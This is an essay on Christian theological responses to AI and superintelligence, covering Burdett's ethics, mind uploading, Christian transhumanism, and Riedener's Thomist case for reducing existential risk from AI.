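Superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans in nearly every field, now attracts some of people's largest hopes for technology. Two articles that Burdett published in 2023 show how he approaches AI. The implications for superintelligence drawn here from his account of promise are this report's inference and shouldn't be attributed to him.

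### What Burdett says about AI

Burdett (2023), in *Proximate and Ultimate Concerns in Christian Ethical Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Christians need two approaches to the ethics of AI. Proximate ethics deals with current and near-term effects, and covers fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Ultimate ethics deals with longer-term effects, such as changes to people's character and deep changes to society, and even with the role AI might have in God's plan for creation. Burdett thinks a church that attends too narrowly to either one often obscures its whole witness in a technological society.

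Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a loan. A proximate question is whether the system unfairly rejects people from one part of town. An ultimate question is what happens to people who get used to never having to judge whether they can trust each other.

The pair doesn't correspond to *futurum* and *adventus*. A society that AI has transformed by 2080 is an ultimate concern, but present causes could produce all of it. Only the question about God's plan clearly goes beyond *futurum*.

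Burdett also does practical work on AI ethics. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) lists him as a participant in a workshop to draft a professional oath for people who build AI. The open letter accompanying the oath (OCTAI, *Oxford Oath and open letter text*) celebrates what AI can do for understanding and well-being, and denies that intelligence gives a machine "divine-like status". A group wrote the letter, so the wording may not be his.

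The second article is about mind uploading, the move from brain to computer that Moravec hoped for. In *The Machine in the Ghost*, Burdett and Leung (2023) argue that uploading makes sense only if a person was always information and the body was incidental. They think this view "devalues physical existence" and compare it to the early heresies of docetism, which held that Christ only seemed to have a body, and gnosticism, which held that divine sparks are trapped in matter and need releasing. They also think the world of pure information becomes a kind of supernatural realm for people who say they don't believe in one.

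Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, find a similar inheritance in Moravec and Kurzweil. Both expect a paradise on Earth, followed by the overthrow of biological life, much as some Christians expect Christ to reign for a thousand years before the old world ends.

One objection is that uploading wouldn't free anyone from matter, because computers are physical too. Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, jokes that an uploaded mind would last forever as long as somebody paid the electric bill. But Burdett and Leung can still complain that uploading treats bodies as interchangeable, because if any hardware that runs the right pattern will do, a person's particular body has no importance of its own.

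They don't object to information as such. Aquinas thought the soul was the form of the body, which is close to saying that something like information makes each person who they are. The philosopher Luciano Floridi says we are our information but still finds transhumanist claims fanciful.

The article seems to conflict with Burdett's book, which says that transhumanists expect nothing from outside the world's own causes. Burdett and Leung address this in a note. For Aquinas, something is supernatural only if creatures can't reach it without God's grace. By that standard, a digital heaven that engineers could build would be entirely natural, even if it looked like another world.

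### If the forecasts come true

Many people who hope for a lot from superintelligence don't want to be uploaded. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an essay that we need to work out how superintelligence can best improve our "lives, work, communities, freedom and safety" (quoted in Peters 2026, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*). In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined the defeat of most diseases and an escape from poverty for billions of people, perhaps within five to ten years (quoted in Peters 2026, *Technological Salvation?*, part 4). He thinks the sight would move many people to tears. In January 2026 he published a second essay, about what could go wrong.

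Some evidence supports these hopes. AI now writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to slides for a July 2026 lecture from Eden Cambridge (2026). Kurzweil's model depends on this sort of feedback, in which AI helps to build AI. A theological argument that relied on AI stalling would therefore be at risk.

Burdett's argument doesn't depend on AI stalling. Suppose that in 2035 a drug designed by a superintelligence cures a woman's cancer, and that later treatments keep her healthy until she is 140. Burdett can be as glad about this as anyone. But the drug does nothing for her grandmother, who died of the same cancer in 1988, and the promise is that God will raise the dead. A superintelligence might reconstruct the grandmother from letters and photographs, but it's far from obvious that the result would be her, and most people who ever lived left neither.

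Burdett also distinguishes eternal life from a very long life. He says on his university project page that a vision of eternal life deserves to be called glorified only when it has been "tempered through the crucible of death". If he means that everyone has to die first, this is too strong, because Paul expected some believers to be alive when Christ returned and to be changed without dying. Burdett could say that what matters is accepting that one's life is in God's hands. Someone who lived to 140 or 1,000 could do that, but no medical treatment would do it for them.

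Peters gives a different reason. He says that radically extending life, or uploading minds, would "only extend original sin indefinitely", and he calls the result an "unredeemed immortality". A tyrant who stopped ageing would still be a tyrant, and his subjects could no longer expect old age to end his rule.

Religious critics of AI often claim both that technology won't deliver what its enthusiasts forecast and that it wouldn't amount to salvation even if it did. New evidence about AI could refute the first claim but not the second, and Burdett needs only the second.

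The second claim applies more narrowly, however. It gives Burdett no reason to object to Zuckerberg's sentence, which isn't about salvation, or to a man who wants AI to cure his Parkinson's disease and hopes for nothing more from it. It also means that Christians can't count a failed AI forecast as evidence for God's promise.

The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's criticism is much broader. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* (2026), she calls AI transhumanism's major accomplishment, and transhumanism a plan to make humanity obsolete. Arvin Gouw, a geneticist and theologian, replies that she conflates AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism. A doctor who uses AI to diagnose cancer isn't making anyone posthuman. Gouw also points out that she criticises transhumanists for thinking progress is inevitable while making destruction sound almost as inevitable, which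 shows that pessimists can also predict the future from present trends.

### Could God keep the promise through engineers?

Christian transhumanists would question the contrast between what God promises and what engineers build. Micah Redding, who directs the Christian Transhumanist Association, argues in Beatrice Institute's *Can Christians Embrace Transhumanism on Their Own Terms?* that people made in God's image have a mandate to take part in what human ingenuity creates. In a definition Peters quotes, Redding says technology may have a role in God's redemptive purposes and "profound significance in God's eschatological future".

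Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion, makes a similar case in his debate with Peters. He notes that Paul describes the resurrected body as imperishable and powerful. Mercer admits that Paul wasn't thinking of modern technology, but he argues that the passage makes radical enhancement thinkable for a Christian. In *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism*, Cannon (2026) calls it reductive when critics describe transhumanism as a desire to escape dependence on others and on God, because he understands it as using technology ethically to enhance human abilities.

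If they are right, AI could be one way God keeps the promise. Christians already say that God heals people through surgeons, so it isn't absurd to think God might do greater things through engineers.

Burdett partly answered this question in a talk on divine providence, included in Santa Clara University's *Videos of Past Events*. According to an abstract on Patheos, he thinks God might work through technology as part of ordinary, secular history. He denies that technology's effects belong to salvation history, the series of events through which God saves people, and says many transhumanists, including religious ones, wrongly think they do. On this view, a cancer drug can be part of God's plan, but it doesn't fulfill God's promise.

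Christian transhumanists could ask why he draws the line there. Peters (2025), in the second part of *Technological Salvation?*, quotes one possible reason from Nathan Mladin, a theologian at the think tank Theos. Mladin says the transhuman body is a project for people to complete, whereas Christians look forward to receiving a resurrected body as a gift. That doesn't settle the matter, because a gift can still require human work, as a donated kidney requires surgeons to transplant it.

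The resurrection of Jesus gives Burdett a better reason, because in the Christian account no human skill contributed to it. Christian transhumanists therefore have a good case that building AI can serve God, but a much weaker case that AI could raise the dead.

Peters seeks a middle position, a "synthesis" in which people use AI as a tool for God's purposes but don't expect it to save them. He prefers the name "Transhumanist Christianity" to "Christian transhumanism" because he wants Christians to choose technologies according to their mission. He compares the theologian to a shopper who feels the avocados before buying any. He largely endorses the "moderate" transhumanism of the philosopher Benedikt Göcke, who accepts enhancements that leave people free and morally responsible. But he thinks Göcke pays too little attention to sin, which greater intelligence doesn't cure.

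Pope Leo XIV makes a similar distinction in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that he signed on 15 May 2026. In a passage that Peters quotes, Leo approves of technology that fits within a human-centred vision of life, and contrasts it with an outlook that devalues human limits and promises "a purely technical form of salvation". Redding could accept that sentence, since he doesn't think salvation is purely technical.

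### The warning without the theology

People who don't believe in God can also think that others expect too much from AI. In the second part of his series, Peters discusses the physicist Adam Becker, whose 2025 book *More Everything Forever* attacks what he calls the "ideology of technological salvation". Becker argues that global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war are mainly social problems, which take persuasion and fairness to solve. He therefore sees no basis for thinking a well-behaved AI would remove every threat to humanity. Peters remarks that Becker reaches this conclusion without any doctrine of sin or hope for grace.

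Becker is persuasive about nuclear war, because cleverer advisers alone don't make two hostile governments trust each other. He is less persuasive about global warming, because if AI helped to make clean power very cheap, politicians would have to ask much less of voters.

A secular reader can take from Becker the practical half of Burdett's warning, that we shouldn't neglect politics because we expect a machine to make it unnecessary. But Becker offers nothing like Burdett's promise, and the political cooperation he recommends has to come from the same people who caused the trouble.

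### Does the promise make people careless?

An atheist could make the same complaint about Christians. If God will raise the dead whatever happens, Christians seem to have less reason to spend money and effort on preventing a catastrophe caused by AI.

Riedener (2021) answers much of this question in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*. He begins with the usual utilitarian case for reducing existential risk. If ten billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 100 million billion future lives. Raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth a billion lives on average.

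Riedener's own reasons come from Aquinas and don't rely on this arithmetic. Aquinas thought humanity as a whole has a duty to continue the species, even though individuals may stay celibate. If we wiped ourselves out, we would fail in that duty completely and could never put it right. We would also be guilty of pride, for overestimating our control over our technology and making a decision about life and death that belongs to God. And we would destroy the only bodily creatures made in God's image.

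He then considers the objection that a loving God wouldn't let us go extinct. He points out that Christians believe God governs the roads too, yet they ought to stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Faith may give a driver some calm, but it doesn't guarantee that she won't crash. The Bible offers no clear guarantee against extinction either. In Genesis, God promises never again to destroy all life *by a flood*, and in Revelation the nations gather for war just before earth and heaven disappear.

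Riedener also thinks the duty is strict. Causing our own extinction through carelessness would be a wrong we committed, which is worse than failing to do a good deed. A company that built a reckless AI couldn't make up for it by giving generously to the poor.

Dominic Roser suggests that Christians may give up some control. Riedener finds this unstable, because he thinks God's existence would require either full caution or none. But Riedener's own position also includes giving up some control. He says that Thomists may not kill an innocent scientist to reduce the risk of extinction, and anyone who obeys that rule has to leave some of the risk to God.

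The promise raises a harder problem than providence does. A believer may accept that extinction could happen and still think it would be less final than an atheist does, because God would raise the dead afterwards. Riedener mentions the idea that we will always live on in some form, but leaves it for another occasion. Suppose, though, that the driver in his example is sure God will one day raise her passengers. It would still be wrong for her to drive drunk, because she owes them her care while they are in the car. So belief in the promise can make a catastrophe seem less final without weakening the duty to prevent it. Aquinas can't tell us whether Christians live up to that duty.

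Riedener's case covers only extinctions in which no other intelligence takes our place, which is an important gap because many people fear that a superintelligence would replace us. His argument about pride still applies, since people would have built something they couldn't control. His argument from God's image is less secure because it depends on what the machine is. Mercer warns theologians not to be too quick to deny that God could create posthuman persons, whereas the OCTAI letter says that intelligence doesn't give artificial systems the same moral worth as humans. Even if Mercer is right, the machine's worth wouldn't give anyone the right to risk the lives of the people it replaced.
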